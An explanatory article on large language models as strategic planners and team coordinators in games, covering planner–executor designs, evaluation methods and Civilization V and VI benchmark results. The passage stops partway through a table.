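# Large language models as strategic planners and team coordinators in multi-agent games

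## What planning and coordinating mean in a multi-agent game

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and answers written requests in writing. It can read a rulebook, compare options and give orders in plain words, so researchers and game studios have put such models in charge of empires in Civilization, armies in StarCraft, great powers in Diplomacy and states in simulated nuclear crises. Often the model works as a high-level planner, which chooses goals or strategies less often than the system makes individual moves, and another part of the system carries them out. In other systems, several models play as teammates and coordinate by sending each other messages.

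### The games

In a multi-agent game, two or more decision-makers, called agents, act in the same world, so each one's result depends on what the others do. The usual formal version is the partially observable Markov game. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines it by a number of agents $N$, a set $S$ of states of the world and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$, an observation function $O_i$ and a reward function $R_i$. A transition function $T$ takes the current state and all the agents' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

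The observation function is needed because an agent rarely sees the whole state, although chess is an exception. A poker player sees one hand of cards and has to infer the rest from the betting. In StarCraft, a war game about building bases and armies, fog covers the parts of the map that a player's units cannot see.

The definition leaves out how long a player takes to decide, which matters a great deal for language models. In a turn-based game such as Civilization, the board stays the same while a player thinks, but in a real-time game such as StarCraft, the enemy keeps moving.

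Games fall into three kinds according to how they reward the agents. If all agents receive the same reward, $r^1 = \dots = r^N$, they are a team, like the cooks in the kitchen game Overcooked, who share one score for the meals they serve. If the rewards always add up to zero, as in chess, the game is zero-sum, and one side can gain only at the other's expense. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive. In Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, two neighbours can both grow by attacking a third, but either can grow faster by betraying the other at the right moment. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) places the problems of trust, deception and commitment in mixed-motive games. Many video games combine these kinds. For example, a two-against-two shooter is a team game within each side and a zero-sum game between them.

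A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick randomly among the three throws with equal probability, since an opponent could exploit any habit.

### Planner and executor

In hierarchical control, a planner picks a goal every so often and an executor makes the moves in between. The executor can be a scripted program, a search algorithm, a trained policy (a rule that maps what a player observes to an action) or the language model itself in a second step. The harness is the software that shows the model the game as text, stores its notes and passes its moves to the game.

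In rough outline, a round starts with the harness describing the situation to the planner, such as three cities, little iron, and a neighbour massing troops in the north. The planner returns a goal, and the executor plays toward it for one turn or for several hundred small movements, without further input from the planner. Control returns to the planner when a timer runs out or an event ends the goal. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, have studied this arrangement since the 1990s under the name of options. An option consists of the situations in which it may start, the policy it follows, and a rule for when it stops.

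A language model has several advantages as the top-level planner over the older options, which are behaviour trees and policies from reinforcement learning. Someone has to write a behaviour tree by hand, as rules that a program checks in a fixed order, and a reinforcement learning policy needs a reward signal and a great many practice games. A language model already has general knowledge, for instance that archers belong behind walls. It takes instructions in ordinary language, so a designer can change its style of play by editing a sentence. It can also start at once, or zero-shot, without any training on the game in question. This last advantage is slightly smaller for famous games, because a model that has never played Civilization, for example, has very likely read about it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that walkthroughs,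 code and recorded play may overlap with a model's training data.

The same model does badly at the bottom of the hierarchy, most obviously because it responds too slowly. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, ran 100 small visual games both live and with the game frozen while the model worked. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them live and 75% frozen. More reasoning effort hardly helped in the live games, but the live pass rate rose to 31% when the model was allowed to write scripts that read the screen and clicked on its behalf, in effect building its own executor. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, add that language models lack the grounded sense of physical space that aiming and steering require. Using a large model at this level is also expensive, because every move requires a paid call.

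The best measurement of how much a ready-made lower layer helps comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in which one mistake can end a run of many thousands of turns. The survey reports, and the original study confirms, that skills nearly tripled progress there and cut inference cost, the price of running the model, by 86%. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models zero-shot, giving them either the game's basic commands or a library of 78 skills written in code, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster at close range. Only the list of available actions changed, while the game settings, observation format and prompt template stayed the same.

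| Average over 14 models | Basic commands | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

Most of the saving came from calling the model about one-fifth as often, because an ordinary processor ran the skill code. Two small models also gained 7.2 times as much dungeon depth from reinforcement learning when they used skills instead of basic commands. That comparison is less exact, since one decision to use a skill can cover many steps of the game.

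Two per cent of NetHack is still very little, and people wrote the skills, so some of the added progress comes from human knowledge of the game. The study supports splitting planner from executor, but it doesn't test coordination because NetHack has only one player. Its most useful lesson may be that basic commands can fill gaps in the skill library. In one game, a guard in a vault demanded that the player drop their gold, which no skill could do, so a model limited to skills could not have complied. The model in this run could use both kinds of action. After trying several skills without success, it dropped the gold with basic commands, left the vault and went back to exploring with skills.

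### Five ways from goal to action

A planner that concludes its side should prepare for war has to pass that conclusion to the game in some form. The form determines how much the planner can express and how often it has to run.

The planner intervenes least when it only adjusts the weights of an existing program. Many strategy games ship with computer opponents that score their options using weights, such as one for soldiers and another for science. The planner raises the weight for soldiers, and the program still chooses every building and troop movement. The side will play competently even if the planner is poor, but the planner cannot ask for anything that has no weight.

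Alternatively, developers can train a handful of skills beforehand, each a policy with its own reward, such as one for attacking and one for holding ground. The planner chooses a skill for each character, and that skill's policy controls movement and aim many times a second. Problems tend to arise when a policy takes control in a situation unlike any in its training.

A planner can also write a chain of steps with conditions: build two barracks, attack the northern base once ten soldiers are ready, retreat if fewer than four remain. The executor checks the conditions as the game runs. This suits slow planners in fast games, because the order to retreat takes effect when its condition is met, even if the model is still generating its next reply. The chain resembles a behaviour tree that the model writes during play.

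In a turn-based game, the model can call game tools directly instead of using a separate executor. The harness offers functions for actions such as moving a unit to a tile or choosing a technology to research, and the model calls one, reads the result and calls the next. To prepare for war, it must then order each unit and each building itself, which gives it the most freedom but also costs the most. Luo and colleagues point out that the tools also help the model, because an interface that lists legal actions or finds routes solves part of the problem that a player with mouse and keyboard must solve alone.

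Finally, the model can write a program in advance that plays the whole match without further calls to the model. This removes the delay of waiting for the model during play, but the program can't respond to an opening its code doesn't cover. Between matches, the model can read the record and revise the program, so planning happens over a series of games.

### One coordinator or several teammates

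When a side has several players, somebody has to divide the work. One solution is a coordinator, a single model that sees what every player sees and plans for all of them at once. Because its orders come from one plan, two cooks won't both run for the same onion unless the plan is bad. However, every player has to wait for that one model to reply, and the number of joint plans grows quickly with the number of players. If each player can be assigned one of four skills, there are 16 possible combinations for two players and 1,024 for five. A coordinator also can't be used in some games, such as those with secret roles, because it would see every player's card and already know what the players are supposed to find out.

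The alternative is to give each player a separate model, which receives only that player's observations and exchanges other information by message. These models may well be copies of the same one, but each has its own information and makes its own decisions. Messages take time to write and read, so a report that the bridge is clear may be outdated by the time a teammate acts on it. Partners can also interpret the same signal differently if they have no shared convention. Researchers use the term "ad hoc teamwork" for collaboration with new teammates without prior coordination. Luo and colleagues argue that it needs its own evaluation because skill gained with familiar partners may not carry over.

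In a pure team game, a message can be late, vague or mistaken, but no player gains by deceiving a teammate. In a mixed-motive game, players can also use messages to gain an advantage over each other. A promise of support may be sincere, or it may set up an attack. Dafoe and colleagues therefore treat making credible commitments as a capability separate from communication.

### How researchers judge these systems

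The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games a system wins. It means little without a baseline, which is the opponent or alternative system used for comparison. Winning 60% of games against experts is much harder than winning 60% against a beginner-level computer opponent. The number of players also matters, since each of four equal players in a free-for-all would be expected to win 25% of games.

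The number of games behind a win rate also matters. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. For seven wins in ten games, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from about 40% to 89%, so the system might be worse than its opponent. For 700 wins in 1,000 games, it runs from 67% to 73%. Even the narrower interval applies only to the conditions tested, so 1,000 games on one map do not measure the win rate on other maps.

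When many players meet in many pairings, researchers often turn the results into Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) gives the formula for the expected score of player A, with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score, $E_A$ is the expected score, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K = 32$, a player rated 1500 who beats one rated 1600 gains about 20 points.

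Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. They also assume that players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, so that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. Strategy games can break this assumption, since an early rush may beat a greedy economy, which beats a cautious defence, which beats the rush. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that in such cases the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom. A table of pairwise results is then safer to use.

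In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system, such as the planner's stored notes, and play the same games again to see how much that part contributed. If the win rate stays about the same, the notes probably contributed little.

### The attribution problem

A win belongs to the whole system, which includes the planner, the executor, the harness and whatever rules people wrote into them. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) calls the difficulty of crediting one component the attribution problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. Their evidence comes largely from programming tests, but games supply a striking example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without written instructions, scored by how efficiently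 a player acts compared with people. Luo and colleagues list these scores for two models, both at high reasoning effort, under two harnesses that differ in how they carry earlier reasoning and conversation forward:

| | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.82 | 99.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79.26 | 97.72 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 24 points in one column and trails by 2 in the other. On average, changing the harness moves the score by about 32 points, and changing the model moves it by about 11. The computing budgets may not match, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the ranking of the two models depends on the harness.

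Zhang and colleagues accept two remedies. The first is to hold the harness constant and vary only the model, which gives a clean ranking under that harness. The second is a factorial design, a grid like the table above, which also shows how models and harnesses interact. For example, the better harness added 45 points to one model and 18 to the other.

For a planner in a game, the same logic means replacing only the planner and keeping the executor, harness, opponents and maps fixed. The replacement can be another language model or a few hand-written rules, but perhaps the most informative one is a planner that picks at random from the same menu of skills. If it wins nearly as often, the wins come mostly from the skills. Because the parts interact, a planner's measured contribution may change with a different executor. For example, a plan to flank the enemy is useless if the executor can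 only move units straight ahead.

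## A language model setting strategy in Civilization V

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes close to changing only the planner. It replaces the strategist in an existing Civilization V computer opponent with a language model and leaves the rest of the program alone. In 2,327 complete games, the models won about as often as the strategist they replaced. It is less clear how much this result reveals about the models, because the same program moved the units on every side.

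### The game and earlier attempts at it

In Civilization V, each player leads a people from its first city to the space age. Players take turns to explore, found cities, research technologies, adopt social policies, and trade or fight with their neighbours, usually for several hundred turns. There are five ways to win:

- Domination: control every civilization's original capital, or make its owner a vassal.
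- Science: be first to build and launch a spaceship.
- Cultural: produce enough tourism to become influential in every other civilization.
- Diplomatic: gather enough delegates to win the vote for World Leader at the United Nations.
- Time: have the highest score when the turns run out, if nobody has won in another way.

Vox Deorum builds on Vox Populi, a free, volunteer-made modification that expands the rules and greatly improves the computer opponent. That opponent already has two layers. A strategic module sets the civilization's goals, and tactical modules, mostly search algorithms, move the units and run the cities.

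Researchers separated choosing a strategy from carrying it out in Civilization before large language models existed. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes a 2010 system by Amato and Shani that learned to choose among four styles of play in Civilization IV while a scripted controller carried out the chosen one.

*CivRealm* (2024) instead had models play Freeciv, a free remake of Civilization II, without a ready-made program to handle tactics. Language models and reinforcement-learning policies both did reasonably well in small exercises but struggled to survive full games. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the reinforcement-learning policies produced too many units, which raised the score quickly but hurt long-term growth. The language models produced better general ideas but couldn't reliably defend themselves, balance their economies or handle a crisis.

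*Digital Player* (2025) put a language model into Unciv, a remake of Civilization V. The model played under simplified rules and could take only diplomatic actions, and the study did not compare it with a human or another computer player. So before Vox Deorum, nobody had shown that a language model could play a whole game of this kind competitively.

### One turn

The harness calls the model just after its civilization's turn ends, so the model can work while the other players move. The harness describes the game in a structured text document with sections on victory progress, current strategies and available options, players, cities, military forces and recent events. The document contains only what a player in that position could see. This format and other reductions cut the number of input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) by up to two-thirds.

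Chen and colleagues print one turn in full, turn 12 of a game in which the model leads Poland. Poland's only city, Warsaw, has a population of three and will finish a shrine in two turns. A warrior from neighbouring Songhai is standing nearby. The model can choose from four grand strategies, one for each victory type except Time, as well as 13 economic strategies and five military ones. Poland is already pursuing Culture and early expansion. After about 450 tokens of reasoning, the model calls the tool that leaves everything unchanged and adds a note that the strategy "is executing perfectly".

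On a busier turn, the model can call several tools. One sets the grand, economic and military strategies. Others choose the next technology, the next social policy and a diplomatic persona made up of 26 numbers for traits such as boldness, loyalty and forgiveness. The model must give a reason for each decision. It can read that reason on the following turn but has no other memory of the game.

### How a strategy becomes a move

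The language model's choice of technology or policy goes directly into the game. Most of its other decisions work through what Vox Populi's developers call flavors, which are weights in the search algorithms that compare possible moves and buildings. For example, the economic strategy "LosingMoney" makes the program less likely to enlarge the army and more likely to construct buildings that earn gold.

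In a simplified example with invented numbers, a city's program scores a new swordsman at 10 and a market at 8, so it would train the swordsman. If "LosingMoney" multiplies military values by 0.7 and gold-earning values by 1.3, the scores become 7 and 10.4, and the city builds the market instead, even though the language model's output named neither the market nor the city.

"WinningWars", a military strategy, similarly makes the tactical program attack more readily and makes cities favour strike forces, mobile units and aircraft over defences. The program still chooses which enemy to attack and from where.

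Halfway through a game, a player may have about 10 cities and 50 units, so this division of labour saves the model many decisions. However, the model can make the army more aggressive but can't order it to hold a particular mountain pass. It also can't declare war or propose a treaty. It can only adjust the persona, and the program may then start a war the model hasn't prepared for. Chen and colleagues think this mismatch could make the models look worse than they are.

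### What happened in 2,327 games

All the games used a tiny map with four players, three of them controlled by the ordinary Vox Populi opponent. The built-in strategist set the fourth player's strategy in 919 games, GPT-OSS-120B in 983 and GLM-4.6 in 425. Both language models are openly available, from OpenAI and Z.ai respectively. They received a plain prompt and no training on the game. All players used the same tactical program.

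Each player was randomly assigned one of 43 civilizations, some of which are much stronger than others. Chen and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate the effect of the strategist after adjusting for the civilization.

Survival rates were nearly identical, at 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, 97.6% for GLM-4.6 and 97.3% for the built-in strategist. This is a large improvement over CivRealm, but it is weak evidence about the models' planning because the built-in tactical program was defending their cities. Chen and colleagues didn't run either model without that program, so the effects of a different game, newer models and a far better executor can't be separated.

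The other main results are percentage-point differences from the built-in strategist. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the strategists were the same on that measure.

| Difference from the built-in strategist | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | −2.65 | −1.61 |
| Best score relative to the game's highest | +1.3 | +1.8 |
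| Domination victories | +31.5* | +7.1 |
| Cultural victories | −23.2* | −9.7 |
| Time spent aiming for Domination | +44.2* | +11.5* |
| Time spent aiming for Culture | −3.6* | +15.6* |

Chen and colleagues call the result a tie because neither difference in win rate is statistically significant (p = 0.182 and p = 0.534), but there could still be a real difference. The p-values imply approximate 95% confidence intervals of −6.5 to +1.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and −6.7 to +3.5 for GLM-4.6. For a player expected to win 25% of games, a drop of 6.5 points would mean losing about a quarter of its wins. The data are stronger evidence against a large advantage for GPT-OSS-120B than against a moderate disadvantage.

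Neither GPT-OSS-120B nor GLM-4.6 did significantly better than the built-in strategist, even though GLM-4.6 has about three times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B.

### What the tie can and cannot mean

The models may plan about as well as the built-in strategist. That would be a respectable result, since experts wrote the strategist's rules and volunteers have contributed to the project for more than a decade. But strategy may also matter so little when every player has the same tactical program that almost any strategist would have tied.

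In this setup, playing as Songhai raised the win rate by 31.7 points, and playing as Babylon lowered it by 19.0. Those differences come from the civilizations' built-in advantages, so they don't show how much a good or bad plan affects the win rate.

The change in victory types is better evidence that the model's choices affected the game through the weights. GPT-OSS-120B spent far more time pursuing Domination, and many more of its victories came that way. This shift would be very hard to explain if the tactical program had not acted on the model's strategy.

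The different mix of victories does not show that the choices were good, because a planner that picked a victory type at random and stuck to it would also produce a different mix. The tiny map may also have affected the mix, since it leaves only three rival capitals to capture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour certain victory types.

GLM-4.6 spent 15.6 percentage points more of its time pursuing Culture than the built-in strategist did, but its share of Cultural victories was, if anything, lower. The grand strategy is only one of several settings, and choosing it evidently doesn't guarantee that the rest of the plan will support it.

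### A strategist that hardly plans

The 2025 experiment had no random or fixed strategist that could distinguish between the two explanations. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, included something close to one. It tested seven language models in 307 eight-player games. A separate 2026 benchmark, also called *CivBench*, uses Civilization VI.

The models now set 34 flavors directly instead of choosing named bundles such as "WinningWars". In another 50 games, four players used the built-in strategist and four used a "Null" agent, which keeps all strategic weights at their baseline values and picks technologies and policies at random. The built-in program still chooses a victory target for the Null agent, but the target affects only some diplomatic actions.

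An eight-player game lasts hundreds of turns and produces only one winner, so the ratings use each player's estimated chance of victory as well as wins. The team trained a statistical model to estimate this chance from the state of the game on every turn. They averaged the estimates, giving later turns more weight, compared each player with the strongest one in the game, and converted the results into Elo ratings. In about 27% of the games used for the estimates, the eventual winner did not have the best average, so the team corrected the standings to put the winner first.

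The built-in strategist has a rating of 1500, and the Null agent, which has almost no strategy, has a rating of 1339. By the Elo formula, that gap gives the built-in strategist an expected score of 0.72 against the Null agent. So strategy matters when the tactics are shared, although the Null agent still comes out ahead more than a quarter of the time. The expected score reflects the two players' relative standing within a game, not how often each wins the game.

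Every language model did better than the Null agent, by a margin that depended on the model and on how the harness presented the game. In the "Simple" version, the model read the full report. In the "Briefed" version, GPT-OSS-120B first condensed the details on cities, armies and events into briefings.

| Rating | Simple | Briefed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
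| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |

The built-in strategist rated 161 points above the Null agent. If that gap measures the value of the built-in strategy, Kimi-K2.5 recovered about 60% of it without briefings and all of it with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 99 points lower with briefings than without. Its exact position is uncertain because it played only 28 games, and some other ratings needed 50 to 60 to settle. Even so, a ranking of these models under one version of the harness would not carry over to the other.

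Four of the 14 combinations of model and harness were statistically indistinguishable from the built-in strategist: the briefed versions of Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, and the simple version of Sonnet. None was reliably better overall. These results make the explanation that strategy barely matters much less plausible, and suggest that the best models plan about as well as the built-in rules.

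The Null agent has some gaps as a control. It combines fixed weights with random research and policies, so its low rating doesn't show which handicap hurts more. It also played only against the built-in strategist, not the language models, and ratings in strategy games can depend on the matchups. Because the follow-up used eight players and a different set of controls, its results don't show how a Null agent would have done in the original four-player games.

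A harder test would compare the models with a sensible fixed plan, such as a short list of technologies, policies and weights left unchanged all game. Neither study includes this comparison. If the fixed plan did as well, the models' ability to read the situation and respond would be adding little.

Four quite different combinations finished within 12 points of one another and close to the built-in strategist. That may be a coincidence, or the tactical program may limit how much any strategist can achieve. Having an expert human set the same weights could show how much improvement is possible. Chen and colleagues designed the benchmark to allow human strategists but left those games for future work.

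The results for particular victory types suggest there may be a little room for improvement. Briefed Kimi-K2.5 has a rating of 1612 in the 17 games where it mainly pursued Domination. But the model chose when to pursue Domination, so its position in those games may already have favoured conquest.

The follow-up also changes how to read the 2025 scores. Both original models had slightly higher scores and slightly lower win rates than the built-in strategist, though both differences are small enough to be noise. Chen and colleagues took this pattern as a possible sign that the models had trouble turning good positions into victories. They later found that the game's score favours Domination and often fails to identify players who are about to win in other ways, so a model that tends to pursue conquest could score well without being closer to winning.

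*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) found similar problems in other games. Investments often bring benefits late, so the player with the higher score may have the weaker long-term position. Across eight strategy games, this happened in 8% to 68% of the pairs of positions compared.

### Stubbornness, wishful thinking and geography

The original models changed their strategies less often than the built-in strategist. GPT-OSS-120B made 34.0 changes per 100 turns and GLM-4.6 made 13.9, compared with 51.6 for the built-in strategist. This happened even though the prompt told the models not to shy away from changing course, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a kind of stubbornness.

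It isn't clear that changing strategy more often would have helped. GLM-4.6 changed its strategies least, and its estimated win rate was no worse than GPT-OSS-120B's. In the 2026 games, most models switched victory targets between two and six times, compared with about 20 for the built-in strategist. They seem to have reconsidered mainly after falling behind, since they usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was well below the 12.5% expected of an equal player.

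The model's notes to itself might contribute to this. In the Polish example, the previous turn's note described the strategy as "executing perfectly", and the new note repeats the phrase. A model that sees its last judgement, but not the several turns of evidence behind it, may be more likely to repeat that judgement. But the example covers only one turn, and nobody has run the games without the notes to check.

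Overly optimistic choices could do more direct damage. The models sometimes chose "WinningWars" when they were losing, instead of "LosingWars", which concentrates on survival, and their civilizations fell faster as a result. This mistake is especially harmful in a system that works through weights, because "WinningWars" reduces investment in defence and the tactical program follows the setting whether or not the war is going well. Chen and colleagues report these cases as anecdotes and don't say how common they were.

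The models also struggled with geography. They received map coordinates as text but often failed to infer what these meant for a war. For example, a model might spend heavily on a conflict with a distant enemy when little fighting was likely. A human player would usually notice the distance at a glance, and Chen and colleagues suggest giving models an image of the map.

*SAGA* (2026) takes a different approach in the CivRealm environment. It converts coordinates into statements about each object's distance, direction and threat, so the model doesn't have to work these out from pairs of numbers. Its planner then sends separate plans to six specialist controllers, for areas such as expansion and the military. SAGA had a higher average final score than five other language-model systems. The comparison tested the whole design, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the map descriptions, and final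 score has its usual limitations as a measure.

### What a game costs

GPT-OSS-120B read an average of 20.35 million tokens per game and wrote 555,267. At the prices Chen and colleagues give, $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, the cost in dollars is

$$20.35 \times 0.04 + 0.555 \times 0.20 \approx 0.93.$$

They report about $0.86. Rounding could explain the difference, since an actual input price of 3.7 cents would produce their figure. In *Vox Deorum 0.6.3*, johnchen estimated a cost of about $0.50 per player per game for a later version of the software.

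Nearly all the cost is input, and the input grows as the game goes on. Later turns have more cities, units and events to describe, and a single turn's description can reach 100,000 tokens. If the input on turn $t$ is roughly $a + bt$, where $a$ is the starting amount and $b$ the increase per turn, then the total after $T$ turns is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a+bt) = aT + \frac{bT(T+1)}{2}.$$

The amount per turn grows linearly, so the total contains a term in $T^2$ and grows quadratically. If a game lasts twice as long, that term roughly quadruples. Output per turn stays about the same, so total output grows only linearly.

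GLM-4.6 used far fewer tokens than GPT-OSS-120B, with 11.68 million for input and about 248,000 for output. It could call several tools at once, while GPT-OSS-120B needed another cycle for each change.

Stronger models can cost much more. In the eight-player games of 2026, the simple version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $51.50 per player per game before any discount for repeated input, compared with $0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B. Chen and colleagues estimated from published hardware speeds that GPT-OSS-120B needs 14.8 seconds for an average turn, which is less than the 20-second minimum that the fastest multiplayer setting allows each player.

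## A language model playing all of Civilization VI

In Vox Deorum, the language model set priorities and an existing program moved the units. *CivBench*, by Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, tests models on Civilization VI without such a program. (It is a different benchmark from the Civilization V one of the same name.) One model moves every unit, chooses what every city builds and negotiates with every rival. It also has to request nearly all the information it uses.

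The models won three of 23 full games against the game's built-in computer opponents. The logs are more informative than the win count because they record what information each model requested and whether it carried out its plans.

### Seventy-six tools and no map

The model plays through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. The harness offers 76 tools, of which 27 return information about the game and most of the others let the model give orders.

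The narration layer, a set of 37 ordinary code functions, produces each reply by turning game data into short structured text. It doesn't use a second language model, so the same question in the same game position always gets the same answer.

Wilkinson (2026), in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, shows the overview for a game as Poland on turn 150. Its four lines list 628 gold, three cities and four units, among other things, but don't mention any enemy. Only a separate call, which lists the model's own units, also reveals a Sumerian man-at-arms two tiles away. A human player would have seen him on the screen. Wilkinson calls this difference the sensorium effect. A model that perceives the game only through separate requests misses whatever it doesn't request.

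The replies give the model some help by flagging much stronger rivals and listing the targets a unit can attack. Some tools also do part of the planning. Glama, a directory of tool servers for language models, describes one tool that ranks the five best city sites near a settler and another that sorts the builders' jobs by urgency. The model can also set a scout to explore automatically.

### The playbook, the diary and the scenarios

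Every model received the same playbook of more than 200 lines, which the team refined over ten games. It includes the warning "You only know what you explicitly query." It sets targets, such as four or five cities by turn 100, and recommends that every 20 turns the model check its relations with other civilizations, progress toward all six types of victory, and the spread of religion. The religion check matters because Civilization VI adds a religious victory to the five types in Civilization V.

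Earlier versions of the playbook contained strict rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn. For the reported games, the team softened these rules into advice, which left more to the model's judgement.

The model must also keep a diary. Before ending each turn, it writes five entries: what happened, how it compares with its rivals, any problems with the tools, its plans for the next five to ten turns, and its predictions. According to Glama, the tool that ends the turn requires all five entries and saves them before the rivals move. The model can reread old entries, which helps once the full game no longer fits in its context window.

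*CivBench* gives an example from turn 87 of a game in which a model plays Scythia. The model calls the overview and then the list of units, which shows a barbarian warrior three tiles from an undefended settler. It orders a horse archer to shoot. The harness estimates about 45 points of damage, and the attack removes 47 of the warrior's 100 hit points. After giving its other orders, the model writes in the diary that it will finish off the warrior on turn 88 and found a city at a named tile on turn 89. Anyone with the log can later check whether the model followed this plan.

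The team designed three scenarios. Ground Control is an ordinary game on one large continent at the fairly easy Prince difficulty. Snowflake uses a small six-armed map and a higher difficulty, and allows only military victory. Cry Havoc puts the model at a severe disadvantage, and the reported results don't include it. Of the 23 games, 19 were on Ground Control and four on Snowflake. Each game cost about $31 to $229 in fees and took two to eight hours, which helps explain why there are so few.

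All three wins were science victories on Ground Control. Claude Opus 4.6 won two of its eight games and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of its six, while GPT-5.4 won none of its eight and Kimi-K2.5 lost its only game. A test found no reliable difference between the models (p = 0.530), so these results can't rank them. Even if all 23 games had been alike, the overall win rate would be uncertain, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 32%. The games date from April 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

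### The game against France

Wilkinson describes a game in which the model seemed to be winning. Midway through, it had the dominant trade network and alliances on every border, and it was close to a diplomatic victory.

Meanwhile, French culture had been spreading across the map for about a hundred turns. To win by culture in Civilization VI, a player must attract more foreign tourists than any rival has domestic tourists. By the time the model recognised the danger, French influence was too strong to stop peacefully, and every countermeasure the model tried failed. It then built two nuclear devices and, on turn 305, used them to level the French city of Toulouse. France still won, but through a different type of victory than culture.

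The late discovery fits the sensorium effect. But the ending suggests a further problem, because the model was already taking France into account and still guarded against only one of the ways France could win, even though a single call to the victory report covers all six victory types. An earlier warning might not have saved the game, since Wilkinson also blames responses that didn't work.

In another of Wilkinson's examples, a model playing India built a dominant scientific economy while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. This model also had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. He chose both games because they are striking, so they can't show how often models miss such threats.

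### How often the models checked

For that, the *CivBench* team counted tool calls. Their Proactive Monitoring Rate is the share of calls that a model spends on the state of the whole game:

$$\text{PMR} = \frac{\text{strategic monitoring calls}}{\text{all calls except infrastructure calls}}$$

Monitoring calls include requests for the victory and diplomacy reports. Infrastructure calls, such as ending the turn, don't count. The average rate was between 0.96% and 2.13%, depending on the model.

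The low percentage alone is weak evidence of neglect. It is low partly because moving units and running cities takes so many calls. Suppose a game lasts 300 turns and contains 3,000 counted calls. A model that followed the playbook exactly would make each of the three recommended checks 15 times, for a total of 45 calls, or 1.5%.

The time between victory checks is better evidence. The playbook advised a check every 20 turns, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. They also did not check more often as the end of the game approached.

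The models followed some of the playbook's other advice much better. Claude and GPT averaged 4.67 cities at turn 100 and Gemini averaged 4.00, all within the recommended range. This is possibly because the overview always shows the number of cities but doesn't prompt the model to ask for the victory report. Founding cities early is also standard advice in Civilization guides, so the models may not have needed the playbook for that.

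In all 20 defeats, the victory report would have shown a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end. The model requested the report during the last 20 turns in 12 of these games but not in the other eight. In those 12, the warning may have come too late, or the model may not have known how to respond to it.

So these games don't establish that more monitoring would produce more wins. A direct test would compare win rates between ordinary games and games in which the harness inserts the victory report every 20 turns. The team suggests scheduled queries of this kind but hasn't tested them. The study also has no scripted player using the same 76 tools. Such a player would help show how much checking a simple routine needs and how often it loses.

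### Plans and what became of them

The diary made a second measure possible. The team took concrete commitments from the planning entries and looked at what the model did over the next ten turns. A commitment names a target, such as a unit, a city or a technology. The Reflection–Action Gap, or RAG@10, gives full credit for an executed commitment and half credit for a partly executed one:

$$\text{RAG@10} = \frac{\text{executed} + 0.5 \times \text{partial}}{\text{all commitments}}$$

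If a model makes 10 commitments, executes five and partly executes two, its score is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. The name is a little misleading, because a higher score means a smaller gap.

Claude scored 48.2% on follow-through, GPT 63.2% and Gemini 65.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Kimi's single game provided too little material to score. Claude had the most wins and GPT had none, so these results don't suggest that better follow-through wins games, though three wins are very little evidence.

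A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted and labelled the commitments. As a check, one of the researchers independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.87, so the labels look fairly dependable. The sample is a bigger concern because it contains only 142 commitments from 27 diary turns in 13 games, and the team didn't choose those turns at random. The intervals are also probably too narrow because they treat commitments from the same game as independent.

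Ten turns might simply be too short a deadline. The team therefore scored the same commitments over other periods:

| Turns allowed | Score for all three models together |
|---|---|
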